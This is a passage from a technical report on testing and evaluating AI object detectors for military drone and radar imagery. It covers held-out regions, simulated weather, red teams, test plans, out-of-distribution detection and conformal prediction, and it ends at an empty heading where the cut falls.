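The third column, which matches the set difference defined above, hardly changed while accuracy fell sharply. The last column rose as accuracy fell, but it would be a poor warning in the field, because a short mission over one kind of terrain will lack many of the training combinations even if the detector handles that terrain perfectly. The correlation also disappeared when the team left out the factor for groups of similar images.

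The results were better for individual images. At 30°, the network got 76% of images right when the training data contained all of their pairs, but only 51% when at least one pair was missing, so missing pairs helped to identify harder images. However, fewer than 4% of the images had a missing pair, and about 93% of the errors were on images whose pairs were all in the training data.

Cody and Freeman compared correct and incorrect answers on six small datasets, using the measure in the last column of the table. The measure was nearly always higher for the incorrect answers, but the size of the gap varied widely. Part of the gap probably arises because there are fewer incorrect answers. A classifier that is 90% accurate on 114 test examples makes about 11 errors, and 11 examples will contain fewer combinations than 103. This would also explain why the gap was larger for more accurate classifiers,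 which make fewer errors.

Coverage is therefore a good way to find gaps in the data, but a low set difference is weak evidence that a detector will work. The Acquisition Innovation Research Center is similarly cautious about CODEX, a coverage tool whose code began as a proof of concept for Maven. The center found that models varied more on combinations missing from their training data. Performance was sometimes related to how often a combination appeared there, but not clearly.

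### Factors nobody listed

All these methods start from a list of factors, which experiments can help to choose. In one method that Lanus and Freeman describe, researchers train a model without a condition, then test it on images with and without that condition. For aircraft in satellite images, resolution, hour of day and biome (such as desert or forest) affected both precision and recall. Season affected only recall, and with ten comparisons, a result that weak would appear by chance about a third of the time.

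The satellite's viewing angle from straight down made no clear difference to the model, although viewing angle mattered greatly for radar. A list of conditions that works for one sensor may therefore leave out something important for another. Such experiments can also test only the conditions that somebody thought to record.

Random samples from real missions are useful because they include factors that testers didn't list, about as often as those factors occur. But they can't include a decoy that an enemy hasn't built yet, and a few hundred encounters may include no examples of a rare factor.

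The 576 combinations have the same limitation. They don't include water on the lens, which could interrupt tracking on the drone boat that used Maven's software. Adding the lens's condition (dry or wet) as a sixth factor would double the list to 1,152. If testers overlook this factor and use only dry lenses, even 172,800 trials without a failure give no upper bound on how often the detector fails with a wet lens.

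## Which tests find these failures before fielding?

A few hundred independent encounters can show how well a detector works in one set of conditions, but testers can afford that many encounters in only a few sets. They need cheaper tests to choose those sets, and a way to find conditions that nobody listed.

### Holding out whole environments

Most teams pick their test frames at random, so the test and training frames come from the same flights. To learn how a model performs in new conditions, a team can group the frames by region, season or camera and withhold a whole group from training. Suppose the vehicle detector's 20,000 frames come from four regions. The team trains a model on three regions and tests it on the fourth, then repeats this until it has held out each region once. It also tests each model on frames set aside from that model's three training regions. The difference between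 the two scores estimates how much performance drops in a new region.

Accuracy can fall sharply at new sites, where Shaya's radar network misidentified most vehicles. The Department of Defense advises keeping the portions of a dataset statistically similar. That suits an ordinary test, but a team that did this for every test set would never test its system on a new region.

A held-out region counts as one trial, however many frames it contains. If the detector would fail in 30% of the regions where an army might fight, a test on one held-out region has a 70% chance of missing the problem. The test needs nine regions to bring that chance below 5%.

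After the rotation, developers usually train a final model on all four regions, and nobody has tested that model anywhere new. Two models trained the same way can behave differently in new conditions, so the tester should hold back one more region for a final test. *Test and Evaluation of AI Enabled Capabilities* (2024), from the Pentagon's AI office (then known as CDAO), similarly draws on the office's experience to advise testers to save data for later because they will almost certainly split it wrongly the first time.

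### Six detectors in mixed weather

Ngu, Taparia and colleagues (2025), in *Multiple Distribution Shift*, ran a controlled experiment of this kind using AirSim, an open-source simulator. A virtual drone took images of a simulated city from random positions, with its camera pointing straight down. The dataset, called MDS-A, has six training sets of 1,000 images each, one without weather effects and five with heavy dust, fog, falling maple leaves, rain or snow. The team trained a separate detector of the same type on each set to find pedestrians, vehicles, natural features and construction.

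The tests ran each detector on 100 new images with its own kind of weather, then on three sets of 1,000 images that mixed several kinds, often at high intensity. The table gives F1 scores, which combine precision P and recall R as 2PR/(P + R).

| Training weather | Own weather | Mixed set 1 | Mixed set 2 | Mixed set 3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.68 | 0.31 | 0.15 | 0.41 |
| Snow | 0.72 | 0.57 | 0.32 | 0.57 |
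| Dust | 0.70 | 0.57 | 0.32 | 0.52 |
| Maple leaves | 0.73 | 0.57 | 0.32 | 0.57 |
| Rain | 0.70 | 0.57 | 0.32 | 0.52 |
| Fog | 0.67 | 0.55 | 0.31 | 0.48 |

Every detector did worse in mixed weather. On the second set, the five trained on bad weather found about a quarter of the objects, compared with 62 to 70% in the weather each was trained on.

The detector trained on clear images did worst on all three mixed sets, which suggests that training on one kind of bad weather helps with others. But the training set for each of the five bad-weather detectors also contained low levels of the other effects.

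The experiment can't show whether the detectors did worse because the weather was unfamiliar or because it was hard to see through. Fog, rain and dust together may hide a car from any detector. Training a seventh detector on mixed weather would have shown how much of the lost performance better data could recover. All the images came from a simulator, so real weather might reduce performance by a different amount.

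Ngu and colleagues then added error-detection rules, which discard detections that are probably wrong. A program learned the rules from the training data. One rule requires the colours inside a box to be green, and another forbids pedestrians and vehicles from overlapping.

The rules helped the clear-weather detector most. On the second mixed set, its precision rose from 16 to 54% while its recall fell from 14 to 13%, so the rules removed about 85% of its false detections. Its F1 score was still only 0.21, because discarding detections can't recover objects that the detector missed. The snow and dust detectors gained two or three points of precision and lost one to five points of recall. The rules made no difference to the other three detectors.

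### Adding fog until the detector fails

Testers can't schedule real fog, so they often add it by computer. They take a clear image, add a little fog, blur or glare, run the detector, and increase the effect until the detector fails. Many benchmarks instead use a few fixed levels. *OD-VIRAT* (2025), for example, applies noise, motion blur, snow and distortion to surveillance images at five levels of severity. Few such tests existed for aerial detectors when *On the Robustness of Object Detection Models on Aerial Images* (2023) introduced two.

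*Robustness of Object Detection of Autonomous Vehicles in Adverse Weather Conditions* (Pettersen and Zhu, 2026) tests how strong an image effect must be before an object detector fails. It uses 100 images of road scenes seen from car height, 60 of them from dashboard cameras, and no aerial or military images. Seven effects were applied in steps of 2.5% up to full strength. A detector counted as failing at the first step where it named a different class or moved its box too far. The table gives the average strength at that step, so a higher figure is better.

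| Effect | Faster R-CNN | YOLOv11s | YOLOv5s | Detectron2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fog | 70% | 61% | 59% | 54% |
| Rain | 62% | 40% | 39% | 40% |
| Snow | 37% | 15% | 19% | 13% |
| Shadow | 51% | 20% | 20% | 10% |
| Sun flare | 84% | 53% | 50% | 55% |
| Brightening | 100% | 25% | 24% | 17% |
| Darkening | 99% | 91% | 89% | 89% |

Faster R-CNN was the most robust to every effect. YOLOv11s is much newer than YOLOv5s but was barely better overall and did worse in snow, so choosing the latest version would not have given a buyer the best model for winter.

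Pettersen and Zhu treat 70% as the fog strength above which relying on Faster R-CNN becomes dangerous. That limit is too generous, because 70% is the average failure point and the standard deviation was 18 points. If the failure points follow a bell curve, half of the images fail before 70%, and one in 20 fails by about 40%. A safety limit should be based on the 40% figure.

The percentages also have no physical meaning. "70% fog" is a software setting, so a unit can't compare it with a visibility forecast. All four detectors lost confidence sharply at the first 2.5% of snow, then recovered as the snow got heavier, which Pettersen and Zhu blame on the software that draws it. Drawn snow also leaves out much of what real snow does, such as covering a vehicle's roof and the tracks behind it.

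Developers can also train a system on computer-drawn weather. When a university racing team did this with a traffic-cone detector, the detector's average failure point rose from 83.9% to 89.6%. Resistance to sun flare improved from 65% to 92.5%, but resistance to snow fell slightly, and more training brought no further overall gain. Part of the improvement may have come from training on the same kind of computer-drawn weather used in the test. *Robust Onion* (2026) raises the same doubt about retrained detectors in general, which may resist noise or may only do better on the kind of data in the test.

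### Simulated scenes and real measurements

In a simulator, testers can control the whole scene, including the vehicle, the ground and the sensor. They build 3D models, generate images from them and run the detector on those images. They then repeat some of the scenes with the real sensor to check whether the detector performs as it did in simulation.

Simulation is fast once the models exist. Camus, Monteux and colleagues (2026) simulated 21,600 radar images in under ten minutes on one graphics card (*Fast Generation of Representative Synthetic Dataset with Salsa to Train ATR Models*), whereas Liu and colleagues needed nearly two years to collect their radar dataset with a real drone.

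One way to measure the realism of simulated images is to train a network only on them and test it on measured images. SAMPLE, a public dataset built for such comparisons, pairs measured radar images of ten vehicle types with simulated versions. It has 806 pairs for training and 539 for testing. Networks trained on its simulated images have identified almost 95% of the measured ones.

In *Combining SAR Simulators to Train ATR Models with Synthetic Data* (2025), Camus, Houssay and colleagues consider that result too favourable. SAMPLE's makers matched the simulated vehicles closely to the real ones, which an army could rarely do with an enemy's equipment. The images also cover only directions from 10° to 80° around each vehicle. In a slightly harder setting, accuracy fell to 66%.

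The French team, from the company Scalian and the defence ministry, used ordinary 3D models from the internet instead and tested its networks on measured MSTAR images.

| Simulated training images | Accuracy on measured images |
|---|---|
| SAMPLE, closely matched vehicles | almost 95% |
| SAMPLE, slightly harder setting | 66% |
| MOCEM simulator, earlier method | almost 71% |
| Salsa simulator | 86% |
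| Salsa with 30 versions of the ground | 87% |
| MOCEM and Salsa together | almost 88% |

Networks trained on measured MSTAR images score about 99%, so training on simulated images instead seems to lower the score by at least 11 points. The loss due to simulation may be smaller, because the French team varied the background at random, which removed the shortcut that the grass in MSTAR images provides. Scalian develops both simulators, so a test by someone outside the company would be useful.

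The 2026 experiments also show that a simulator can easily leave out an important condition, in this case ground roughness, which few testers would have thought to list. Radar waves bounce between a vehicle and the ground in a pattern that depends on how rough the ground is. When the training images didn't allow for this variation, accuracy fell by more than 4%.

All these results come from training on simulated images, but a tester needs to know whether a detector that fails in simulated snow also fails in real snow. Testers can check this by running the detector on matched simulated and real scenes. Suppose it misses 20 of 100 launchers in the simulated scenes and 20 of 100 in the matching real ones. The totals are equal, but if the misses are unrelated, only about four launchers will be missed in both sets. If 16 are missed in both, the simulator predicts failures well.

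The Department of Defense cautions that the available methods can't validate a simulation for conditions without live data, and that a system's behaviour may change abruptly in those conditions. A simulation of flight in snow therefore needs to be checked against at least a few real flights in snow. The department also warns that tests may miss important faults unless they run the system's actual software on its intended processor.

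### Tests that need no labels

Labelling video from a new region takes time, but testers can use metamorphic tests to find some errors before the labels are ready. A metamorphic test changes an input in a way that has a known effect on the right answer. If a tester mirrors a frame, the detector's boxes should be mirrored too. If the tester brightens the frame slightly, the boxes should not move. Any other result means the detector was wrong on the original frame, the altered one, or both.

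Pettersen and Zhu's fog test compares each of the detector's answers in fog with its answer on the clear image. Brightening changed YOLOv5s's answer at an average strength of 24% and never changed Faster R-CNN's. *On the Robustness Evaluation of 3D Obstacle Detection Against Specifications* (2024) describes a similar comparison for laser scans of roads, with shifts of no more than two centimetres.

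A detector can pass these tests while being consistently wrong, because they only check whether its answers match. It would pass, for example, if it called a bus a launcher in the original, mirrored and brightened frames. The tester also has to choose changes that preserve the correct answer, since thick enough fog would hide a truck from a human observer too.

Differential testing compares two or more detectors on the same frames. Suppose two detectors classify 1,000 vehicles in unlabelled video and disagree about 180. At least one of them is wrong each time, so they make at least 180 errors between them, and their average error rate is at least 9%. An analyst can label those 180 vehicles first. The same comparison can show whether compressing or retraining a model has changed its behaviour.

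Disagreement between two detectors shows that at least one is wrong, but agreement is much weaker evidence that both are right. Two detectors that both rely on gravel to recognise launchers will agree even when both are wrong. Testers should therefore compare detectors that were trained on different data, if they can get them.

### Playing the enemy

A red team tries to defeat the detector as an enemy would. The tester sets a realistic budget and decides what the team may know, for example letting it watch how the detector responds but not see the code. The team studies the detector, tries different approaches and adapts when one fails. The tester then repeats the successful approaches in new runs, because the best of many attempts may have succeeded partly by luck. The tester reports the success rate of the best approach instead of the average across all of them.

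The Marines' trial of a person detector was roughly this kind of test. Few results from such tests are public, partly because armed forces have good reason to keep them secret.

Red teams can find weaknesses that tests based on a list of weather and terrain conditions would miss, but a team that finds none may have lacked time or imagination. The Department of Defense recommends adversarial tests, including simulated ones, particularly when testers can't examine the model itself. Red-team results also go out of date, so the exercise needs repeating after fielding. The Pentagon's AI office, the CDAO, expected adversaries to "adapt to target system weaknesses" (*Test & Evaluation of AI Capabilities*, 2022).

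### The Pentagon's shared test tools

Pentagon programmes have often built their own test software, with little assurance that it would work elsewhere. Bennet (2022), in *DOD Office Launches Software Prototype Challenge for AI Test and Evaluation*, reported that the department's AI office asked companies for prototypes of shared tools in November 2022. The programme, called the Joint AI Test Infrastructure Capability (JATIC), began with models that classify images or detect objects in them. It tests only the model, not the drone that carries it or the analyst who uses it.

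JATIC offers tools for most of the methods above. Kitware's Natural Robustness Toolkit alters images using models of particular sensors, which should be more realistic than drawing fog on a photograph. Another tool measures how similar two datasets are. IBM's Adversarial Robustness Toolbox runs attacks on a model, and RealLabel looks for mistakes in the labels. Terminus splits a dataset evenly across its subgroups, which is useful for an ordinary test, but a tester who wants to hold out a region needs to keep all of that region's data out of the training set.

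There is little public evidence from users. CDAO surveyed military programmes before expanding the tools and found widespread interest in shared test infrastructure. It also identified three problems: testers who knew little about AI, tools that were hard to use across different military systems, and a lack of tools for realistic conditions. The survey is good evidence of demand, but it doesn't show whether JATIC has met that demand.

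Other accounts come mostly from people who build or promote the tools. *JATIC Capability Demonstration* (Payne, 2024) shows a test workflow on VisDrone, a dataset of drone images. Kitware's *CDAO JATIC* (2024) reports a one-year, $2.2 million award for further work and describes wider adoption as a goal. MITRE, a non-profit research organisation, has offered a student project to assess how usable and relevant the tools are. None of these accounts gives the number of programmes using JATIC or describes a fault found with it before fielding.

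### A test plan for the vehicle detector

Suppose an army wants to use the drone detector in a new region, D, to help analysts find missile launchers. The developer has labelled video from regions A, B and C. An independent tester collects video in D with the unit's camera. The developer sees neither the video nor any results until the scored test is over.

1. During development, the team trains on two of its three regions and tests on the third, in rotation. If accuracy drops sharply, it collects more varied data.
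2. The tester runs metamorphic and differential tests on unlabelled video from D, and analysts inspect the frames where the answers conflict.
3. The tester adds fog, blur and glare to clear frames from D and records the strength at which the detector loses one launcher in 20.
4. The tester simulates combinations such as netting in snow under a low sun, then flies a few of the worst to check the simulator.
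5. The tester fixes the model version, the alarm threshold and the pass marks, then flies the scored test in D.
6. A red team gets two weeks to hide launchers, and the tester repeats whatever works.

Steps 2 to 4 help the tester choose the conditions for the scored test, which must use different flights. Suppose these steps point to fog and netting as the main dangers, and the unit also expects snow. The tester then runs as many separate encounters in each of the three conditions as the contract clause required.

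| Condition in region D, by day | Launchers found, out of 200 | Other vehicles flagged, out of 2,000 | Recall that a pass supports |
|---|---|---|---|
| Clear, no snow | at least 170 | at most 29 | above 80% |
| Clear, snow on the ground | at least 170 | at most 29 | above 80% |
| Light fog | at least 132 | at most 29 | above 60% |
| Partial netting, clear | at least 132 | at most 29 | above 60% |

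The marks for fog and netting are lower because the analysts in this example will also search those frames by eye. As in the contract clause, each mark includes a margin for chance at 95% confidence.

If the detector passes everywhere, the tester can write:

> By day over farmland in region D, from 500 to 1,500 metres, the tested version finds more than 80% of the listed launchers in clear weather, with or without snow on the ground, and more than 60% in light fog or under partial netting. It flags fewer than 2% of other vehicles. These figures apply only to the tested camera and alarm threshold. They do not cover night, forest, towns, other regions, netting in snow, or the concealment methods listed in the red team's report.

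A detector that fails only in fog could still enter service with fog excluded from its operational design domain. But the tester should be careful with partial passes, because a detector that falls just short of the requirement in all four conditions would still have up to a 19% chance of passing at least one by luck.

At 40 encounters a day, the 800 launcher encounters would take 20 days of flying, plus the wait for fog and snow. Another service might not accept the result. Courtney (2026) reports in *The AI Acquisition Nexus* that the US services have no joint standard for sample sizes or adversarial scenarios, so each sets its own. If the testers wrote down the reason for each pass mark, a second service could at least judge whether it needs to repeat the test.

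### Comparing the methods

| Method | Cost | Realism | Chance of revealing an unlisted condition |
|---|---|---|---|
| Held-out environments | Low with existing data, high with new flights | High | Good, if the condition occurs there |
| Graded degradation | Low | Low to moderate | Very low |
| Simulation | High to build, low per image | Moderate, if field results support it | Low, except for new combinations |
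| Metamorphic and differential tests | Low | High on real video | Moderate |
| Red team | High | High in the field | Good, but depends on the team |

The tests differ in how likely they are to catch a problem such as water on the lens, which interrupted tracking on a drone boat. A graded test would reveal it only if someone thought to draw droplets, and a simulation only if someone had modelled them. Video from a few days at sea would probably include wet lenses even if nobody had planned for them. Differential tests on that video might pick out the affected frames, unless the detectors all failed in the same way.

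A programme that can use only one of these methods should therefore collect real video somewhere the developer has never worked. Graded and label-free tests are a sensible second choice because they are cheap enough to run on every new version. Simulation is worth its cost mainly when a programme needs thousands of combinations or can't safely stage the real scene. A red team should take priority over simulation for any detector that an enemy has a reason to fool, which includes most detectors of military vehicles.

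## Can a system recognise that it has left its training conditions?

Tests before fielding can't cover every condition a system will meet on a mission. Engineers can add an out-of-distribution (OOD) detector, which flags inputs unlike the training data while the system is running. Current detectors often flag images that look very different from those data, but they are much less reliable with a new vehicle that resembles a known one. This is a serious weakness for an army trying to spot an enemy's latest equipment.

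### From an image to an alarm

An out-of-distribution (OOD) detector scores how unfamiliar each input is and raises an alarm if the score passes a threshold. Engineers usually set the threshold using familiar images, for instance so that 5% of them trigger a false alarm. Most methods calculate the score from numbers that the classifier already produces.

The simplest method raises an alarm when the classifier's highest class probability is low, for example 40% instead of 94%. It fails when a classifier assigns a high probability to a kind of object that was not in its training data. The classifier in the earlier example gave a 94% probability of "truck" both to a real truck, whose raw scores were 4, 1 and 0, and to an unknown vehicle, whose raw scores were −6, −9 and −10.

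The energy score keeps the information that those probabilities lose. It is

E(x) = −T × log(sum of exp(f_i(x)/T) over all the classes),

where f_i(x) is the raw score for class i and T is a setting, often 1. High energy means that no class matched well. The truck's energy is −4.1 and the unknown vehicle's is 5.9, so a threshold of zero would separate them. Real cases are rarely so clear, because training usually rewards a classifier only for the differences between its raw scores. Nothing forces the scores for an unknown vehicle to be low.

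Another method measures distance from the training data. Before a network produces raw scores, it turns each image into a list of numbers called features. Engineers calculate the average features μ_c for each class c and a matrix Σ that describes how the features spread around those averages. For a new image with features z, the score is

smallest value over all classes of (z − μ_c)ᵀ Σ⁻¹ (z − μ_c),

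which is the square of the Mahalanobis distance. A difference counts for more in a feature that rarely varies. If one feature has a standard deviation of 1 and an unrelated one has a standard deviation of 10, a difference of 5 adds 25 to the score in the first and only 0.25 in the second.

Developers can also train several networks and measure how much they disagree:

disagreement = H(average prediction) − average of H(each prediction),

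where H is entropy, a measure of uncertainty that is 0 for a certain answer and 1 for an even choice between two. Suppose three of five networks are certain that a vehicle is a truck and two are certain that it is a launcher. The disagreement is 0.97. If all five instead rate it 60% truck and 40% launcher, the disagreement is zero, because they agree that the image is ambiguous. Five networks need about five times the computing power, which a small drone may not have, and networks that share a shortcut will agree when they are wrong.

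In *Out-of-Distribution Detection Methods Answer the Wrong Questions*, Li, Lu and colleagues (2025) argue that none of these methods measures whether an input comes from outside the training conditions. Class probabilities show how uncertain a model is between its own labels, and features show whether the model represents an image unusually. But a classifier trained to tell trucks from cars may not have learned what distinguishes a dog from either. When the team trained a network on aeroplanes, cats and trucks and then showed it dogs, the distance method did barely better than guessing because the dogs' features overlapped with the cats'.

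More training data can make disagreement between networks less useful for detecting unfamiliar objects. Training on additional images of familiar objects reduces the uncertainty in the networks' coefficients, so they disagree less, even though there are just as many unfamiliar objects in the world.

### 630 alarms from 10,000 frames

Suppose a drone records 10,000 frames, of which 200 are OOD. A detector that catches 70% of the OOD frames and has a 5% false-alarm rate will raise 140 correct alarms and 490 false ones, so 22% of its alarms will be right. It will also miss 60 OOD frames. Most alarms are false because OOD frames are rare, as with the launchers earlier. If half the frames were OOD, 93% of the alarms would be right, but the detector would miss 1,500 OOD frames.

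Researchers often report FPR95, the false-positive rate when a detector accepts 95% of familiar inputs. A false positive here is an OOD input that passes as familiar, not a false alarm. The detector in the example accepts 95% of the familiar frames and misses 30% of the OOD ones, so its FPR95 is 30%.

The other common measure is AUROC, the chance that a detector scores a random OOD input as more unfamiliar than a random familiar one. Guessing gives 0.5 and a perfect detector gives 1. AUROC covers every possible threshold, including many that no unit would use, so a detector with a high AUROC can still perform poorly at the threshold a unit does use.

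Hodge and colleagues recommend writing requirements as two rates instead of asking for a "robust" detector. For the drone, the requirement might be to flag at least 70% of OOD frames and at most 5% of familiar ones.

### Near and far

*COOkeD* (2025) describes a common distinction between near-OOD images, which show new classes but otherwise look like the training images, and far-OOD images, which also differ in things like style or lighting. Near-OOD images, such as the usual camera's footage of a new type of launcher on the usual farmland, are harder to detect than far-OOD images, such as holiday photographs.

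Li and colleagues tested 14 models on ImageNet photographs and several sets of OOD images. Methods that use class probabilities or raw scores, including energy, had an average FPR95 of over 60%. At that rate, a detector would catch fewer than 80 of the 200 OOD frames in the example and raise 490 false alarms.

Newer image models do better, even in a hard near-OOD case. *Which Dwarf Is This?* (2026) tested whether a program could recognise near-identical dwarf statues and reject those missing from its reference set. With the threshold set to accept 90% of known statues, the program wrongly accepted 67% of unknown ones using features from CLIP, 38% using DINOv2 and 22% using DINOv3. DINOv3 is a large improvement, but the program still rejects 10% of known statues, twice the false-alarm rate in the drone example. DINOv3's AUROC of 0.926 gives a more favourable impression than these error rates.

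Larger models alone probably won't remove the problem. Li and colleagues trained a simple classifier on the features of both familiar and OOD images, an advantage no real detector has. Even with features from the largest DINOv2 model, the classifier's AUROC stayed below 0.95 on a near-OOD test. They call the remaining error irreducible, though a more flexible classifier might remove some of it.

Results on military images vary widely. *Open-Set Automatic Target Recognition* (Safaei, VS and colleagues, 2022) trained networks on five types of vehicle and tested whether they could reject three others.

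| AUROC | Visible, 1,000 m | Thermal, 1,000 m | Visible, 3,000 m | Thermal, 3,000 m |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Highest class probability | 0.96 | 0.94 | 0.90 | 0.86 |
| Extra yes-or-no classifier for each type | 0.99 | 0.96 | 0.92 | 0.88 |

Both methods got worse with distance, as the vehicles appeared smaller. At 3,000 metres the scores also varied by several points between runs, which used different random choices of unknown vehicle. The team used known positions to crop the image around each vehicle, so the test did not measure whether a system could find the vehicle.

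*Adaptive Residual Transformation for Enhanced Feature-Based OOD Detection in SAR Imagery* (Lee and Kim, 2024) reports a similar test on the MSTAR radar images, with five known vehicle types and five unknown ones. One of the methods tested compares the features of new images with those of the training images. The table shows that method's results with different amounts of training data.

| Training images | AUROC | FPR95 |
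|---|---|---|
| 1,784 | 0.92 | 22% |
| 893 | 0.90 | 24% |
| 448 | 0.81 | 60% |
| 180 | 0.73 | 74% |
| 90 | 0.53 | 93% |

With 90 images, the method was hardly better than guessing. The choice of vehicles mattered as much as the amount of data. When Lee and Kim swapped the known and unknown types, still training on about 450 images, FPR95 rose from 60% to 92%. Success with one set of unknown vehicles is therefore weak evidence that the method will work with another. Even the better figures may be too favourable, because a method could reject an unknown MSTAR vehicle partly because of the grass around it.

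### A new scene and a new object

A truck in snow and a new type of launcher may both be unlike the training data, but they call for different responses. The classifier can still label the truck correctly, whereas any label it gives the launcher will be wrong.

Many researchers use "out-of-distribution (OOD) detection" to mean only detecting classes that were absent from the training data. Under the definition in *COOkeD*, a truck in snow counts as familiar if the system was trained on trucks, and flagging it is an error. A buyer who wants a warning when it snows could therefore get a detector designed to ignore snow.

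In practice, detectors often confuse the two cases. In *OpenEarthSensing*, Xiang, Xu and colleagues (2025) trained models on satellite images of 94 categories and tested OOD detectors on images from other satellites, drones and infrared sensors. Average performance fell by about 20 to 30% when the angle, height, resolution or time changed, and by 30 to 40% when the type of sensor changed. The detectors often flagged familiar categories as OOD. Most of the dataset's categories are scenes rather than objects, so the size of the fall might differ for vehicles. More elaborate methods didn't solve the problem, and most of the methods that needed special training did worse than using the model's highest class probability.

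In outlier exposure, developers add odd images to the training data and train the classifier to give low-confidence predictions for them. Li and colleagues found that this improved detection of most new classes but reduced accuracy by more than 10% on images of familiar classes under changed conditions, even though the classifier should still recognise them.

Testers can measure both abilities by adding familiar classes in changed conditions to the test, as *A Benchmark and Evaluation for Real-World Out-of-Distribution Detection Using Vision-Language Models* (2025) does. A detector would also be more useful if it could indicate what had changed, so *Beyond Binary Out-of-Distribution Detection* (2025) tries to distinguish types of shift. Software can clean up a noisy image, for example, but an analyst has to examine a new launcher and eventually add a label for it.

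### Unfamiliar inputs and wrong answers

A system can encounter something new and still work properly. Hodge and colleagues give the example of a robot that learned to avoid collisions in buildings with white ceilings. A black ceiling is unfamiliar but makes no difference to the task, so an alarm about it would be a nuisance.

A system can also give wrong answers on familiar images, as the drone detector did when it confused white vans despite hundreds of examples. Other familiar images are ambiguous, such as ImageNet photographs with more than one reasonable label. Li and colleagues found that uncertainty-based methods could barely distinguish these from OOD photographs, with an AUROC of about 0.6.

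Suppose the classifier in the 10,000-frame example is wrong on 5% of the familiar frames and half of the OOD ones. It then makes 490 errors on familiar frames and 100 on OOD frames. If the alarms within each group are unrelated to the errors, they flag about 25 of the errors on familiar frames and 70 of those on OOD frames, or 16% of all errors. Sending every flagged frame to an analyst would leave an error rate of 5.3% on the remaining frames, only slightly below the 5.9% for all frames.

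A model's estimate of its own uncertainty might catch more errors on familiar frames, but this depends on the sensor. *Uncertainty-Aware Multimodal Anti-UAV Detection via Evidential Fusion and Conflict-Discounted Belief Aggregation* (2026) describes a system that finds drones in colour and infrared video. Its estimated uncertainty was higher when it placed a box badly around a drone in colour video, but didn't separate good boxes from bad ones in infrared. Target size didn't explain the difference.

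That analysis left out frames in which the system found nothing. More generally, when a detector misses a launcher, it draws no box and so gives no uncertainty score for it. Only a score for the whole frame could warn an analyst to look.

### What a detector can't learn in advance

An ideal OOD detector would compare how common an image is among OOD inputs with how common it is among familiar ones:

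p(x | OOD) / p(x | familiar).

Training data contains information about the bottom half of this ratio but not the top half.

Li and colleagues illustrate the problem with a single measurement that averages 0 for familiar inputs and 2 for OOD inputs, with both following a bell curve with a standard deviation of 1. Engineers who knew this could flag readings above 1.64. This rule would flag 5% of familiar inputs and catch 64% of OOD ones, and no other rule with the same false-alarm rate could catch more. Engineers who didn't know the OOD average might instead flag readings more than 1.96 from zero in either direction. This rule also flags 5% of familiar inputs but catches only 52% of OOD ones. However, if the OOD inputs average −2 instead, the first rule catches almost none, while the second still catches 52%.

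Fang (2024), in *On the Learnability of Out-of-distribution Detection*, proves that out-of-distribution (OOD) detection is impossible to learn in several settings, but also finds that some of the conditions behind these results may not hold in practice. Garov and Chaudhuri (2025), in *A Closer Look at the Learnability of Out-of-Distribution (OOD) Detection*, show that it can be learned in several of these settings under a looser definition of learning. The strict definition requires a fixed amount of data to be enough for every problem, while the looser one lets the amount depend on the problem. This is encouraging for research but less helpful to an army, which can't know beforehand how much data an unknown problem requires.

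Recognising unfamiliar inputs is much easier when the system has some information about what might appear. Hodge and colleagues cite work in which CLIP, a model trained on images paired with text, detected near-OOD images with over 90% accuracy when it was given the names of the new classes. This approach could be useful to an army, which can often name enemy vehicles that it has no pictures of.

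Developers can also add an "anything else" class to the classifier, but this works only if the class's training examples resemble the unfamiliar inputs that appear later. Li and colleagues trained a network to recognise keyboards and porcupines, with cups and skyscrapers as examples of "anything else". It correctly rejected bottles and cans but had trouble with hamsters and mice, which are more like porcupines.

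### Checking the conditions directly

A system can recognise some departures from its training conditions without an OOD detector. A drone's clock can show that it is flying at night, and its altimeter can show that it is above 1,500 metres. Checks like these can enforce the written limits of the operational design domain. The OOD detector is then needed for conditions that nobody listed.

Shaya suggests a similar rule for radar. Because the angle of each image is known, the system can calculate how far it is from the nearest training angle for each candidate vehicle type and refer the image to an analyst if the gap is large. In Shaya's experiment, networks tended to mistake vehicle types that had no training images at the test angle for types that did. At a 30° gap, accuracy was 29% on the types without those images but 81% on the types with them, so a user might not suspect a problem.

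Shaya didn't test the rule. It works only if the system checks every vehicle type that could be present. If the system checks only the type the network names, which is often well covered, it will find plenty of training images at that angle and accept the wrong answer. But checking every type means sending an analyst all images from any angle at which the training set lacks even one plausible type. If that is too many for an analyst to handle, it would be better to collect the missing images.

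### Conformal prediction

A classifier can also give several possible answers when its confidence is low. Conformal prediction determines how many it should give and guarantees how often the list will include the right one.

The common version uses a calibration set of n labelled images that the model didn't train on. For each image, engineers calculate an error score, such as one minus the probability the model assigned to the correct class. They sort the scores from smallest to largest and take the one at position (n + 1)(1 − α), rounded up, where α is the share of lists that may be wrong. With 99 images and α = 10%, this is the 90th score. If that score is 0.85, the system lists every class with a probability of at least 15%. A vehicle that the model rates as 70% truck, 20% launcher and 10% tank gets the list "truck or launcher".

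The list includes the correct class at least 90% of the time even if the model is poor, but a poor model produces longer lists. Engineers can extend the method to an object's position, as *Robust Vision-Based Runway Detection through Conformal Prediction and Conformal mAP* (2025) describes for aircraft landing systems.

The guarantee holds on average, but not necessarily for each class. If launchers are 1% of vehicles, the system could leave every launcher off its lists and still reach 90% overall by being correct for about 91% of the other vehicles. Engineers can avoid this by calibrating each class separately, if they have enough examples of launchers.

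The guarantee also requires new images to come from the same distribution as the calibration images. *Pitfalls of Conformal Predictions for Medical Image Classification* (2025) found that the guarantee held on familiar data but failed when the source of the images changed or when only the mix of classes changed.

*Conformal prediction beyond exchangeability* (2022) shows how much of the guarantee can survive a shift. If engineers give each calibration image i a weight w_i, then in the form that *Non-Exchangeable Conformal Risk Control* (2023) uses,

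coverage ≥ 1 − α − sum of w̃_i × d_i.

Coverage is how often the list contains the right answer, and w̃_i is image i's weight divided by one plus the sum of all the weights. The distance d_i is 0 if swapping image i with the new image makes no statistical difference, and 1 if the two images could never have come from the same source.

Suppose 800 of 1,000 calibration images show summer, 200 show snow, and the drone is now flying over snow. If d_i is 1 for the summer images and 0 for the snowy ones, equal weights guarantee coverage of only about 10%, though actual coverage may be much higher. Giving each summer image a weight of 0.01 raises the guarantee to 86%. Using only the 200 snowy images would restore it to 90%, so weighting is most useful when the conditions can't be separated so clearly. *Theoretical Foundations of Conformal Prediction* (2024) suggests, for example, giving more weight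 to recent data.

Weighting can't help if the calibration set contains no snow. *Conformal Prediction Adaptive to Unknown Subpopulation Shifts* (2025) describes methods that adjust to a changed mix of known groups. They met the coverage target in all of the paper's test environments, while the standard method fell short in some. An army could use them when the proportions of farmland, forest and snow change, but not for terrain it has never filmed. None of these methods can correctly name a vehicle that isn't on the list of labels.

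### After an alarm

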